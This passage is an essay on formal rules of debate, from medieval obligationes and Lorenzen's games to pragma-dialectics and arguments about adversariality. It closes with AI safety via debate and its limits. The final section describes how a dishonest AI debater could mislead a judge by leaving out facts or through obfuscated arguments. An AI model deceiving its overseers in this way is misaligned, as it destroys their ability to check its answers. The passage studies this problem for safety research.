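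When debaters are assigned sides, the audience can no longer treat a debater's choice of side as evidence. Suppose people who choose their own side choose the true one 60 per cent of the time. Hearing one of them support an income tax multiplies the odds that the tax is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, before she gives any reasons. If a tournament organiser or the designer of an AI debate assigns her side by coin flip, the factor is 1, so the odds don't change. Murphy was right that her statement is then weaker testimony. But assigning sides also lets the audience hear a serious case for views that no volunteer would have defended.

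Random assignment also helps to separate the strength of a case from the skill of its speaker. If Harvard wins one debate arguing for the income tax, that may show only that Harvard had better debaters. But if hundreds of teams draw lots for sides and the side defending the tax wins 70 per cent of the debates, skill is unlikely to be the explanation, because the draw will have divided the good speakers fairly evenly. The result could still reflect the judges' prejudice in favour of the tax.

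*Switch-side debating meets demand-driven rhetoric of science* (Mitchell, 2010) describes how American government agencies have used structured debates to assess intelligence and plan policy. An agency that does this shouldn't then rely on one debater's estimate of the facts, however well she knows the subject. If it assigned the sides at random, it could average both teams' estimates, since arguing opposite sides will tend to push their errors in opposite directions.

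## What do fully formal rules of debate guarantee?

Fully formal rules determine the correct reply from the form of the sentences and the record of what each debater has said, whereas most debate rules need somebody to decide whether an argument is good. Medieval logicians came close to fully formal rules in games called *obligationes*. Ordinary university disputations addressed real questions, but in these games the respondent usually defended a sentence that everybody knew was false, so he couldn't win by showing that it was true.

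### Burley's game

Walter Burley, a master at Oxford, wrote down what became the standard rules in 1302. The opponent gives a starting sentence, which the respondent accepts if it could be true. The opponent then proposes other sentences one at a time. Read (2013), in *Obligations, Sophisms and Insolubles*, explains how the respondent must answer each one:

1. He grants it if it follows from the starting sentence together with his earlier answers.
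2. He denies it if it conflicts with them.
3. Otherwise it is "irrelevant", and he answers by what he knows of the facts. He grants it if it is true, denies it if it is false, and says he doubts it if he doesn't know.

He loses if he contradicts himself before the opponent calls time.

Suppose the starting sentence is "Every man is running", and the respondent is a man sitting in a lecture hall. The opponent first proposes "You are running". The respondent denies this because it is false and doesn't follow from the starting sentence alone, since he hasn't yet granted that he is a man. When the opponent then proposes "You are a man", he has to deny that too, although it is true, because it conflicts with the starting sentence and his denial that he is running.

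If the opponent reverses the order of the two sentences, the respondent grants both. He grants "You are a man" because it is true, and "You are running" then follows.

An opponent can use the order of his questions to make the respondent grant almost any falsehood. In one of Burley's examples, a respondent in Oxford accepts the starting sentence "You are in Rome". The opponent then proposes "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop", which the respondent has to grant because its first half is true. It follows from the two sentences that he is a bishop. The same trick works for any false sentence that is compatible with a false starting sentence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes*, this didn't trouble Burley, because the game was about logical relations between sentences and not about their truth.

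The rules guarantee that a respondent whose answers have been consistent so far can always reply consistently to the opponent's next sentence. If granting and denying that sentence both led to a contradiction, his earlier answers would already entail both the sentence and its opposite, so they would not have been consistent. Catarina Dutilh Novaes, whose argument Read reports, concludes that the respondent can always win if the starting sentence is possible. He may still fail to find the consistent reply, because he has to recognise what follows from everything he has said. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical method can determine, for every argument involving "all" and "some", whether the conclusion follows.

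The guarantee also requires that the facts not change during the debate. If the respondent truthfully grants "You are sitting" and then stands up, a truthful answer to the same sentence would now contradict his first. Burley therefore required all answers to describe the same instant. A harder case in Burley's *Obligations* starts with "You are running or you should grant that you are running". The opponent then proposes "You should grant that you are running". Nothing yet obliges the respondent to grant that he is running, so he denies it. But his denial, together with the starting sentence, entails that he is running, so now he *should* grant that, and the sentence he denied has become true. Burley replies that an answer is about the moment when the opponent spoke, and at that moment the sentence was false.

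### Swyneshed's revision

Roger Swyneshed, who wrote at some time between 1330 and 1335, wanted to stop the order of the questions from affecting the answers. He did it by changing what counts as relevant. Under his rules, the respondent considers only whether a sentence follows from or conflicts with the starting sentence, and ignores his earlier answers. This is how the two sets of rules treat "Every man is running":

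| Rules | Order of proposals | "You are running" | "You are a man" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burley | "You are running" first | Deny | Deny |
| Burley | "You are a man" first | Grant | Grant |
| Swyneshed | Either order | Deny | Grant |

Swyneshed's respondent gives the same answers whatever order the sentences are proposed in, and nobody can trick him into granting that he is a bishop. But he has now granted that every man is running and that he is a man, while denying that he is running. If the opponent joins the two sentences he granted and proposes "Every man is running and you are a man", he denies it. The combined sentence doesn't follow from the starting sentence alone, and it is false because not every man is running.

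Swyneshed accepted this result. Read defends him by pointing out that granting a sentence differs from calling it true. The respondent keeps two accounts, one of what his starting sentence commits him to and one of how things are, and each is consistent. This works as long as everybody knows which account an answer belongs to. In a dispute about a real thesis, these rules would let people accept every premise of an argument against them and still reject the conclusion. Socrates could not have refuted anyone under them, because he always combined several separate admissions.

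Uckelman (2012) also objects, in *Interactive Logic in the Middle Ages*, that if earlier answers don't matter, the opponent can write out all his sentences in advance and doesn't need to stay for the answers. She compares Burley's game to an oral examination, in which the examiner responds to what the student has said, and Swyneshed's to a written one.

Another Oxford logician, Richard Kilvington, proposed in the 1320s that the respondent should answer as he would if the starting sentence were true. Being in Rome wouldn't make him a bishop, so he could refuse the sentence that leads to that conclusion. Kilvington's rule is closer to how people usually reason from a supposition, but the debaters have to agree on what else would be true, and they can't always work that out from the sentences. Most later authors kept Burley's rules.

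### What were the games for?

No record of an actual game survives, so historians infer the purpose from the treatises. Read thinks the games were exercises in logic. His best evidence is an anonymous treatise of the 1330s, which explains that the art trains a respondent to notice what he has granted, so that he doesn't grant two incompatible things. The treatise compares him to a liar, since both need a good memory.

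Paul Spade suggested instead that players were exploring what would happen if the starting sentence were true. That fits Kilvington's version but not Burley's, in which the respondent may have to grant that he is a bishop merely because he supposed he was in Rome. In *Roger Swyneshed's obligationes*, Dutilh Novaes describes Burley's version as a game of keeping one's answers consistent. Since Swyneshed's respondent need not keep his answers consistent, she asks whether his version was a game of recognising what follows from a sentence.

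An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry considers whether the modern thesis defence comes from these games. At some European universities, "opponents" still question the candidate. On this view, the respondent was defending the beliefs that guided his answers to irrelevant sentences. But then his thesis was not the sentence he had agreed to defend, which makes the name hard to explain.

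The view that the games were exercises has the best support, because a medieval author describes them that way and because different teachers could have used them to train different skills. It also explains why nobody minded the opponent's tricks. The thirteenth-century logician Nicholas of Paris, whom Uckelman discusses, called the games dialectical in how they work but sophistical in their aim, since the opponent wants to trap the respondent. A trap does no harm when both players know the starting sentence is false and want to practise escaping.

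### Winning whatever the opponent does

Logicians gradually abandoned *obligationes* in the early modern period. In 1958 the German logician Paul Lorenzen returned to the idea of logic as a contest and used it to define words such as "and", "or" and "if". His 1960 paper, published in Spanish as *Lógica y Agón* (2024), traced the discovery of logic partly to the ancient search for a defence against sophists who could argue that black was white. He thought rules had turned an unregulated fight into a real contest.

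Lorenzen developed the games with Kuno Lorenz. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) explains, each logical word has its own rule for attack and defence:

| The speaker states | The other player challenges by | The speaker must then |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Choosing one of the two and asking for it | State that one |
| A or B | Asking which | State whichever one he likes |
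| If A, then B | Stating A | State B |
| Not A | Stating A | Attack A if he can, since he has no defence |

Another rule restricts only the proponent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic*, he may not state a simple sentence, one without logical words, until the opponent has stated it. A player who has no move left loses.

Suppose Ana, who wants to cut down the chestnut, claims that if the trunk is rotten and hollow, then it is rotten. Her neighbour Ben challenges her:

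1. Ben states that the trunk is rotten and hollow.
2. Ana asks him for the first part.
3. Ben states that the trunk is rotten.
4. Ana can now state this too, which answers his challenge.

Ben has no move left, so Ana wins. She needed no evidence about the tree, because she only repeated what Ben was forced to say.

Lorenzen counts a claim as valid only if the proponent has a winning strategy, a way of winning whatever the opponent does. A single win isn't enough, because the opponent may have played badly. Suppose Ana claims that if the trunk is rotten *or* hollow, it is rotten. Ben states that it is rotten or hollow, and she asks which. If he carelessly answers "rotten", she repeats it and wins. If he answers "hollow", she can't win, so her claim isn't valid.

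Which claims are valid depends on the rules of the debate. Suppose Ana says that the trunk is rotten or it isn't, and Ben asks which. She can't say that it is rotten, because he hasn't said so first, so she answers that it isn't. Ben attacks by stating that it is. Ana could now give that answer too, if the rules let her go back and change hers. If they do, she always wins, as classical logic requires. Lorenzen's original rules don't allow this, which suited his view that a mathematician may assert "A or B" only if he can prove one of them. The Nyāya rule against shifting one's reason also restricts second attempts, but its purpose was to decide who had lost, not what counts as logic.

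### Keeping a record of commitments

The Australian philosopher Charles Hamblin wanted formal rules for conversations that are more like ordinary arguments. In *Fallacies* (1970) he defined a dialectical system as "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues" (quoted in *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'*, 2010). Each speaker has a commitment store, a public list of the statements he has made or accepted and not withdrawn.

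In one of Hamblin's systems, when Ana says that the trunk is rotten, the statement goes into her store of commitments. It also goes into Ben's unless he immediately denies it or says that he isn't committed to it. If he rejects it and asks why, she must withdraw it or give a reason, which goes into the stores in the same way. If she later says that the trunk is sound, Ben can point to the two entries and demand that she withdraw one.

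A store records what people have said, and Hamblin did not assume that they believe it or that the entries are consistent. This avoids some of the problems that earlier traditions had with motives, because anybody can check the store to see whether a debater has contradicted himself, whereas the arbiters in Jayanta's comedy could not see whether a debater was envious.

The system also gives a debater a way out of loaded questions. Alexinus asked Menedemus whether he had stopped beating his father, and allowed him to answer only "yes" or "no". Under Hamblin's rules, a question that offers alternatives commits the hearer to the claim that one of them is true, unless he refuses that commitment. But a debater who doesn't object thereby accepts whatever he has just heard. An opponent could exploit this by talking quickly, which Aristotle had already listed as a foul.

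Withdrawing a statement raises a harder problem. Krabbe (1999) compares statements to promises, because both bind a speaker's later behaviour to some extent. If Ana could withdraw any statement freely, Ben could never hold her to an argument, but if she could withdraw none, she would have to keep defending a claim after he had shown that it was false. Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) addresses this problem by describing two forms of persuasion. In the permissive form, people may usually take back what they said, though the other side can challenge them if their remaining commitments still imply it. The rigorous form is closer to Lorenzen's games and makes withdrawal much harder. Debaters can use the permissive form for most of a discussion and switch to the rigorous one to test a particular inference.

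### Is a quarrel a kind of dialogue?

Walton and Krabbe also thought that the right rules depend on what people are trying to do. As Macagno recounts, Walton had built his earlier models partly on Hamblin's work and partly on that of Krabbe and the logician Else Barth. The 1995 book distinguishes six main types of dialogue:

| Type | Where it starts | What it should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting opinions | A resolution by argument |
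| Inquiry | A claim nobody has proved | A proof or disproof |
| Information seeking | One person knows something another doesn't | The other person learns it |
| Deliberation | A practical choice | A decision |
| Negotiation | Conflicting interests | A deal both can accept |
| Eristic | Personal antagonism | A provisional accommodation |

Suppose Ana offers to repair Ben's wall if he lets her cut down the chestnut. Her offer is reasonable in a negotiation, but it gives him no reason to believe that the trunk is rotten. Walton thought that many fallacies arise like this, when someone switches from one type of dialogue to another without the other person's agreement. Switching may be harmless, because people can stop to negotiate and then return to the argument.

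Plato and Aristotle described eristic as a corruption of real argument, but Walton and Krabbe treat it as a useful type of dialogue, since a quarrel can replace a physical fight and bring out grievances that people would otherwise hide. Their classification makes the accusation of eristic easier to discuss, because Ana can ask Ben whether he still wants to settle the question about the tree. But she can't use it to determine whether his answer is honest, or to settle any disagreement they may have about which type of dialogue they are having.

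### The ten rules of pragma-dialectics

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed pragma-dialectics at the University of Amsterdam in the 1970s. They combined the study of how people use language with the study of critical dialogue. According to *Delivering The Goods In Critical Discussion* (1998), they took their inspiration from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people make progress by exposing their ideas to criticism. Their best-known work is a list of ten rules for people who want to resolve a difference of opinion. Keating gives the full list, which divides by purpose into five groups:

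| Purpose | Rules | What the neighbours may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Let people raise doubts, and make them answer | Freedom; obligation to defend | Ben may not stop Ana from raising the matter, and she may not refuse to support her view. |
| Represent both sides accurately | Standpoint; unexpressed premise; starting point | Ben may not attack a plan to cut down *every* tree, invent an assumption for Ana, or pretend that she has agreed to something. |
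| Give reasons that support the claim | Relevance; validity; argument scheme | Ana may not offer beside-the-point remarks, invalid deductions, or a badly chosen comparison or expert. |
| Bring the dispute to an end | Concluding | Ana may not maintain her view if her defence fails, and Ben may not maintain his doubts if it succeeds. |
| Keep the language clear | Language use | Ana may not say that the surveyor "found it dead" when he meant one limb. |

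Van Eemeren (2009), in *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness*, applies the obligation to defend a claim to a Dutch newspaper report from 1981. Mr Geertsma hinted that somebody's money had come from a suspicious source, then said he couldn't prove it and finding out wasn't his responsibility. Van Eemeren answers that it was his responsibility, because he had made the allegation.

Like Hamblin, the Amsterdam school deals with public commitments. *Putting Pragma-Dialectics into Practice* calls this "externalization". A debater who says "I accept that" takes on the obligations of someone who accepts it, whatever he privately thinks. Socrates, by contrast, demanded that people say what they believe. Relying on public commitments makes the rules easier to apply, but a discussion can then end in full agreement without changing anybody's mind.

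*The Rabbit In The Hat* (2002) raises the question of how to justify a list of rules like these ten. Keating reports van Eemeren's answer that the rules must pass two tests. Together they should exclude all fallacious moves, with each rule needed to do so, and the people in the discussion should find them acceptable. However, the Amsterdam school also defines a fallacy as a violation of the rules. If that is the only definition, any list excludes all fallacies, even a list with a single silly rule. The first test therefore needs some independent idea of what goes wrong in a bad argument, such as that it prevents people from settling the question on its merits. Acceptability is weaker evidence, because people can agree to bad rules.

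### Which rules came from older traditions?

Historians can document some of the borrowing. Uckelman notes that Burley's description of the players' jobs nearly quotes Aristotle's *Topics*. In both, the defender tries to blame any absurdity on the sentence he is defending. Hamblin plainly borrowed from the medieval logicians, since he included a version of their game among his own formal systems. He also knew about Indian debate, which has a chapter in the Advanced Reasoning Forum's reprint of his *Fallacies* (1970), but that doesn't show that he took any rule from it.

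Pragma-dialectics has more recent origins. The ADAB project's *Response to Answers by Prof. Shahid Rahman for the Expert Consultation Sessions* quotes van Eemeren and Grootendorst on their debt to Barth and Krabbe, who had built on Lorenzen. Barth and Krabbe treated fallacies as moves that the rules of rational argument cannot generate, and pragma-dialectics kept that idea.

Modern scholars noticed other similarities afterwards. Keating uses pragma-dialectics to analyse Nyāya debate. Its language-use rule forbids deliberately misinterpreting the other side, which is what a quibble does, and several Nyāya points of defeat resemble pragma-dialectical rules. But he doesn't claim that these rules came from India. The ADAB project examines whether Islamic disputation theory fits Lorenzen's framework, and leaves the question open. If people arrived at these rules separately, the similarities are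 better evidence that the rules address a common problem than if one school had copied another.

### Consistent, finished and possibly wrong

Formal rules guarantee consistency most fully in Burley's game, but consistency rules out very little. If an opponent asks twenty logically independent yes-or-no questions, all 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible sets of answers are consistent. Only one set is entirely true, and a respondent who has accepted a false starting sentence may have to give one of the others.

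The rules also differ in whether they ensure that a debate ends. Lorenzen's games are finite because challenges break sentences into simpler ones and the rules limit repetition. Burley's game can continue until the opponent calls time. In a Hamblin dialogue, Ben can ask for a reason for every reason Ana gives. Islamic theorists ended such a series at evident premises, but a sentence's form doesn't show whether it is evident.

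A public record of commitments is probably more useful than either, because it helps whether or not the debaters are right. If the manager of Ana and Ben's building had one, he could see that Ana first said a limb was dead and later said the whole tree was. Computer scientists have used Walton and Krabbe's dialogue types to write protocols for software agents that persuade, question or negotiate with one another, and a program can keep such a record without forgetting anything. But the record contains only what the debaters put into it. If neither mentions that pruning would make the tree safe, the manager may decide wrongly even with a complete record.

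Lorenzen's games need no judge, because both players can see when one of them has no move left, but they deal only with logical form. The Amsterdam rules cover much more of what goes wrong in real arguments, so somebody has to decide whether a comparison is good or a phrase is too vague. The textbook publisher LibreTexts calls the world these rules describe utopian, since everyone in it is calm and would rather resolve the argument than win.

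Relevance is the hardest of these judgments to make formal. For Burley it meant only that a sentence follows from or conflicts with what the respondent has already accepted, so the opponent could bring up bishops at any time. The Amsterdam rule uses the word in its ordinary sense. Ben's remark that his grandmother planted the chestnut is relevant if the manager is deciding what the neighbours value, but not if he is deciding whether the trunk is safe. Ben and Ana may disagree about which of these the manager is deciding, and they can't tell which from the form of Ben's sentence.

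## Can rules keep a debate honest when the debaters are not?

Suppose Ana knows that pruning would make the chestnut safe, but wants the tree gone because it shades her balcony. She has studied the ten Amsterdam rules and will break them only where she expects nobody to notice. The manager is fair but knows little about trees and has one afternoon to decide. Philosophers disagree about what could protect him. Some think it depends on Ana's character. Others think good rules can protect him whatever her character, and a third group thinks rules work only among people who already want to follow them.

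### The sophist's skill and the sophist's purpose

Aristotle says in the *Rhetoric* that what makes someone a sophist is "not his faculty, but his moral purpose", whereas anyone with the skill is a dialectician, whatever his purpose. In the *Metaphysics*, he says that philosophy differs from dialectic in the kind of ability it takes, and from sophistry in the purpose of the philosopher's life.

If the difference lies in purpose, nobody can reliably identify a sophist from a single argument, because a sophist will use a good argument when he has one. Campbell (2025) argues in *Sophistry and apparent wisdom in Aristotle* that Aristotle's sophists want a reputation for wisdom as well as victory. They earn it by leading people into contradictions and then presenting their own controversial doctrines as the way out. If so, sophists are even harder to identify, because an observer might have to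 follow one through many debates to see what he was doing.

Andrew Aberdein and Daniel Cohen have revived the emphasis on character in what they call virtue theories of argument. Aberdein set out his version in *Virtue Argumentation* (2006). These theories start from the arguer's habits and motives, such as open-mindedness, humility and honesty, rather than from the argument or the rules. Cohen asks what would make the participants say afterwards, "Now that was a good argument". Aberdein reports that Cohen thinks the virtues may be necessary for such an argument but are not sufficient.

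Focusing on the debaters' character explains faults that don't show up in any one move, such as never changing one's mind. It also has precedents in Plato's age limit for dialectic, the Nyāya ideal of dispassion and al-Ghazālī's warnings about envy. In the simple model of cheating, good character is a dislike of winning by tricks, which deters cheating even when there is no chance of exposure and penalties therefore have no effect.

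But the manager has to decide whether to trust Ana, and he can't see her character. Suppose honest debaters volunteer a weakness in their own case eight times in ten, and dishonest ones only twice in ten. Hearing a debater do so then multiplies the odds that the speaker is honest by four. Once dishonest debaters learn this, they will volunteer some harmless weakness just as often, as Ana could by admitting that the chestnut is lovely in spring, and hearing one will no longer change the odds. Aristotle advised questioners to object to their own case now and then because it puts people off their guard. The manager would have the same problem with an AI debater that somebody had told to mislead him.

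Critics of virtue theories also deny that character affects whether an argument is good. José Ángel Gascón, in *Brothers in arms*, largely agrees with Tracy Bowell and Justine Kingsbury that a speaker's vices can cast doubt on a claim but don't normally justify rejecting an argument. He allows exceptions where we have to trust the speaker to give us all the relevant evidence. Ana's case is one of these, because the manager can check what she says about the trunk but has to trust her not to leave out anything relevant.

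### Judging moves and ignoring motives

Gascón reports that the founders of pragma-dialectics based their rules on public commitments because nobody has access to other people's states of mind, and because it isn't clear how far people are accountable for their own.

There is a good case that motives needn't matter at all. Gascón, in *Competitive debates and argumentative virtues*, compares following rules with paying taxes. Most people don't pay for the reasons that justify the tax, yet the money still funds roads. *General Introduction to the Project: The Enterprise of Socratic Metaethics* observes that ideal reasoners would not need rules of order or a set format, and calls such devices "muzzles and restraining leashes". On this view, rules exist because some people are dishonest, so it would be odd to object that they assume honesty.

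The founders themselves said that their rules are necessary but not sufficient for resolving a disagreement, and that the debaters' states of mind and social circumstances also have to be right. We can still ask how much the rules alone would help the manager.

Rules work well against open fallacies. Ana's old trick with the surveyor's report gained her 1 if Ben missed it and lost her 1 if he exposed it, and it was worth using because he had only a 30 per cent chance of exposing it. Under the judges' guide for the World Schools Debating Championships, which Gascón describes, judges should treat a weak argument as weak even if the other team misses the flaw. If the manager does this and catches half of what Ben misses, the chance of exposure rises to 65 per cent and the trick loses Ana 0.3 on average, so she will stop using it even if she is no more honest than before.

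Selective truth is much harder to deter. When Ana keeps quiet about pruning, everything she says is true. If Ben brings it up, she can say she hadn't thought of it and faces no penalty, so with the same 30 per cent chance of exposure, her silence is worth 0.7. The manager could penalise omissions, but he can't tell a debater who hid a fact from one who never knew it, so he would punish honest ignorance too. A better rule would let Ben ask her directly whether she knows of any other way to make the tree safe. She would then have to mention pruning or tell a lie that somebody might later catch, though this depends on Ben thinking to ask.

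Clutter works by using up the judge's time. Suppose the manager has time to check five reasons. If Ana gives five and one is a trick, he will find it. If she gives twenty and he checks five at random, he has a 25 per cent chance of finding it, and the trick is worth 0.5 again. All twenty can be relevant to the tree. A limit of five reasons would restore the manager's advantage, but it would also stop an honest debater with twelve good reasons from giving them all.

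Rules about moves don't govern the choice of topic, because somebody makes that choice before the first move. *Why Debate?* (Boyd, 2026) discusses a series of televised debates that the American network CBS announced in December 2025, including one on whether feminism has failed women. Boyd objects that the format presents two answers as equals whether or not they deserve it, and that putting a question on national television makes it look pressing. Ana can do something similar by getting the manager to ask whether the tree should come down instead of how to make the courtyard safe. Pruning is an obvious answer only to the second question.

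The linguist Deborah Tannen, whom Gascón cites, suggests one remedy: discussions with three positions instead of two. If a third speaker had been asked to find an alternative to felling the tree or leaving it alone, they would probably have thought of pruning it.

The Amsterdam rules even help a persistent debater. Their first rule gives everyone an unconditional right to put forward any view, and the founders admit that someone who has just lost may therefore start the same dispute again with the same person. If the manager would wrongly side with Ana one time in five, and his errors are independent, five attempts give her a 67 per cent chance of at least one wrong verdict. One wrong verdict is enough, because removing the tree can't be undone. The manager could refuse to reopen the matter without new evidence, but then a person who lost only because he misunderstood an argument would have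 no second chance. That is a serious drawback when the judge is fallible.

### Gascón's case for character and rules together

Gascón thinks that rules and virtues serve different purposes, and that people may need the right dispositions to apply the rules at all. His best evidence concerns sincere debaters. The Amsterdam rules forbid invalid deductions, so debaters have to recognise their own. In an experiment that the psychologist Jonathan Evans describes, people had to say whether a conclusion followed from its premises. They accepted 71 per cent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56 per cent of valid arguments with unbelievable ones. In another experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and the other that it doesn't. Each group thought the study that contradicted its view was worse.

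People also notice bias in others more readily than in themselves, which tempts them to dismiss an opponent as biased instead of answering the argument. Because they aren't aware of their own bias, trying hard to follow the rules may not help. Gascón reports a more hopeful claim by the psychologist Emily Pronin. She says that explaining the effects of bias to people achieves little, but teaching them that they can't detect their own bias by looking inward tends to remove this blind spot.

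The experiment on deductions is worrying for the manager too. If he already believes that old trees are dangerous, he may accept a bad argument from Ana without checking it, even if he means well. Evans suggests that people accept arguments uncritically when they like the conclusion and check the logic only when they dislike it. Ben dislikes Ana's conclusion, so he will check her argument and might save the manager from accepting a bad one. A procedure that gives Ben time to reply makes use of his bias and doesn't require him to be virtuous.

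Rules can therefore work even among people who are not disposed to follow them. Ana gave up her trick about the surveyor because she expected to be caught. But the rules did need a manager who cared enough to check and a debater who minded losing. Gascón, writing on what he calls argumentative bullshit, argues that the greatest threat to argument is indifference to supporting one's claims with reasons. Even an indifferent debater will respond to penalties if he wants the verdict. Taking the verdict away has no effect on a speaker who only wants attention, because he gets it whether he wins or loses.

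If character matters, it would help to know whether debating improves it, but Gascón finds the evidence inconclusive. He thinks competitive debates probably improve skill in argument, but the philosopher Alessandra Tanesini warns that a contest can make arrogance and cockiness look admirable. However, a 1993 study by Kent Colbert found that debaters became readier to argue but less verbally aggressive. Gascón suggests giving teams points for finding agreement with their opponents. By his own reasoning, an insincere team would then look for agreement just for the points, though the audience might still benefit.

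### Is opposition part of the problem?

Some philosophers think the problem begins with asking people to argue as opponents. Janice Moulton's *A Paradigm of Philosophy* (2003, first published in 1983) criticises what she calls the adversary method, in which philosophers defend claims against the most extreme opposition they can find. As she presents the case for the method, a claim that survives the strongest criticism is more likely to be right than one that hasn't faced it, and any gentler test would give some claims an unfair advantage. She objects to treating the method as the only or best way to evaluate philosophy.

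Her main argument is that claims usually belong to larger systems of ideas. A critic who attacks them one at a time has to grant most of the system for the sake of argument, and when he wins, the other side fixes the flaw and keeps the conclusion. Vague claims are especially hard to refute, because their defenders can put off answering every counterexample until they have worked out the details.

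An argument that defeats an opponent can still be a poor guide to what to do. Moulton's best example is an argument she admires, which Judith Jarvis Thomson made in 1971. Thomson granted, for the sake of argument, that a fetus is a person. She then imagined someone who wakes up connected to a violinist and must stay connected for nine months to keep him alive. If that person may disconnect herself, then abortion isn't wrong just because the fetus is a person. Moulton thinks this works very well against an opponent who relies on personhood. But a woman deciding whether to have an abortion also has to consider her duties to other people and the life the child would have, and Thomson's argument barely touches on these.

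One reply is that politeness has drawbacks too. *Adversarialism in Philosophy* describes how surgeons discussing research are courteous to the speaker in public and scathing in the hallway afterwards, without ever telling the speaker what they think. This is a good reason to criticize openly, but it doesn't answer Moulton's complaint that philosophers neglect other ways of reasoning.

Trudy Govier separates opposition from hostility. In 1999 she argued, roughly, that if I hold a claim, I must think its denial is wrong, and so that people who accept the denial are mistaken. If I argue for the claim, those people are in that respect my opponents. She called this minimal adversariality, and used "ancillary adversariality" for the name-calling, dogmatism and intolerance that often accompany it. In *Reflections on Minimal Adversariality* (2021), she admits that the argument has gaps. For instance,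 somebody may argue for a claim only to explore how one could justify it. She still maintains that anyone who tries to support a conclusion is committed to denying whatever is incompatible with it and to answering objections.

This seems right, but it establishes opposition only between claims. John Casey argues in *Adversariality and Argumentation* (2020) that even arguments that involve agreement can be adversarial, because people can't choose their beliefs at will and changing them can be burdensome. Someone who argues with me is therefore, on his account, trying to change something I don't directly control.

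Govier had also recommended politeness to keep hostility out. Hundleby, in *Aggression, Politeness, and Abstract Adversaries*, replies that this assumes politeness is free from gender. Govier now accepts that people often consider a strong objection rude when a woman makes it but would accept it from a man. A judge who marks debaters down for rudeness could therefore penalise two people differently for the same objection.

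Sharon Bailin and Mark Battersby go further than Moulton and hold that arguers need only cooperate. Stevens and Cohen (2018), in *The attraction of the ideal has no traction on the real*, agree that arguers who cared only about improving their understanding would probably always cooperate. But real arguers have other goals, and *Adversariality and Ideal Argumentation* attributes to Stevens and Cohen the view that imperfect people should not try to approximate the ideal. The courtyard example shows why. If Ana and Ben both disclosed everything, the manager would hear the whole truth. But if only Ben does, the manager hears all the weaknesses of Ben's case and none of Ana's, which may leave the manager worse off than if both had argued as opponents.

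Catarina Dutilh Novaes thinks a debate can aim at both truth and victory. In her view, people are adversaries when their interests can't both be satisfied, and an argument should be as adversarial as the existing conflict between them. Two scientists who attack each other's results may be cooperating, since both want to know whether the results hold up. When interests do clash, she thinks asking everyone to be agreeable hides the conflict and can favour whoever has more power.

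This is sensible advice for people who know how far their interests conflict. Ana and Ben could jointly hire a surveyor to examine the trunk and still argue as opponents about what to do with the tree. But Ana will say she cares only about safety. If the manager believes her and asks the two to work it out together, he loses the scrutiny of Ben, the only person with a reason to doubt her. Until the manager has some evidence that they want the same thing, he should let Ben argue against her.

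## What do the classical rules suggest for debates between AI systems?

Ana could keep quiet about pruning because the manager knew less about trees than she did. People who train AI systems can be in the manager's position. They reward a system when a judge approves of its answer, so if the judge can't recognise a wrong answer, they may end up with a system that gives convincing wrong answers. AI debate adds an equally capable opponent, in the hope that it will show the judge what is wrong with the answer.

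### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on this game:

1. Two systems see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge decides which system said the most useful true things.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum, and training adjusts both systems to win more often.

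After training, people can use a system's answers without holding a debate each time. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a system trained to win will do best by being honest. Irving and colleagues say it is an empirical question whether the claim holds in any particular setting.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. This continues until one system has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one of many possible lines of argument, but each system has a reason to pick its best reply at every step. A system that drops Alaska and suggests Hawaii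 loses, much as a Nyāya debater lost for shifting his thesis. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this rule would be unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they argue. They want training to produce systems that give the best answer at the start.

A weak judge could settle a claim too large for it to check alone. Suppose a system states how many primes there are in a range of about a million numbers, and the judge can only add and test whether a single number is prime. The system must also give the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If they do but the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too. The opponent picks that half, and the system has to divide it again. After twenty halvings, one number is left for the judge to test, and doubling the range adds only one more halving.

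Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to a feasible amount of computation can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes. With only one debater, the same judge could decide only problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check.

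In the paper's only experiment, which was small, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels chosen by the debaters. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if the evidence debaters reveal can't itself be a lie, which is easier to ensure with pixels than with most arguments.

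### Arguments that nobody can check

Even debaters who never lie can keep a judge from the truth if the debate is too short. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model a debate in which each side reveals facts one at a time to a judge with limited patience. If the answer depends on no more facts than one debater has time to reveal, an honest debater can reveal them all and the truth wins. Suppose instead that the question is whether the number of heads among six coins is even, and each debater can reveal five facts. The honest debater reveals five of the coins while the other reveals unrelated facts. The judge then has to guess, because the sixth coin could make the number of heads odd or even.

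A more serious problem arises when a debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the mistake. The 2018 proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this by breaking a simple question into parts that are very hard to check. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that the opponent may then only be able to guess at random where the mistake is. If the argument has a hundred steps and the opponent can challenge one, the guess has a 1 per cent chance of being right. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had arisen unplanned when people debated physics questions.

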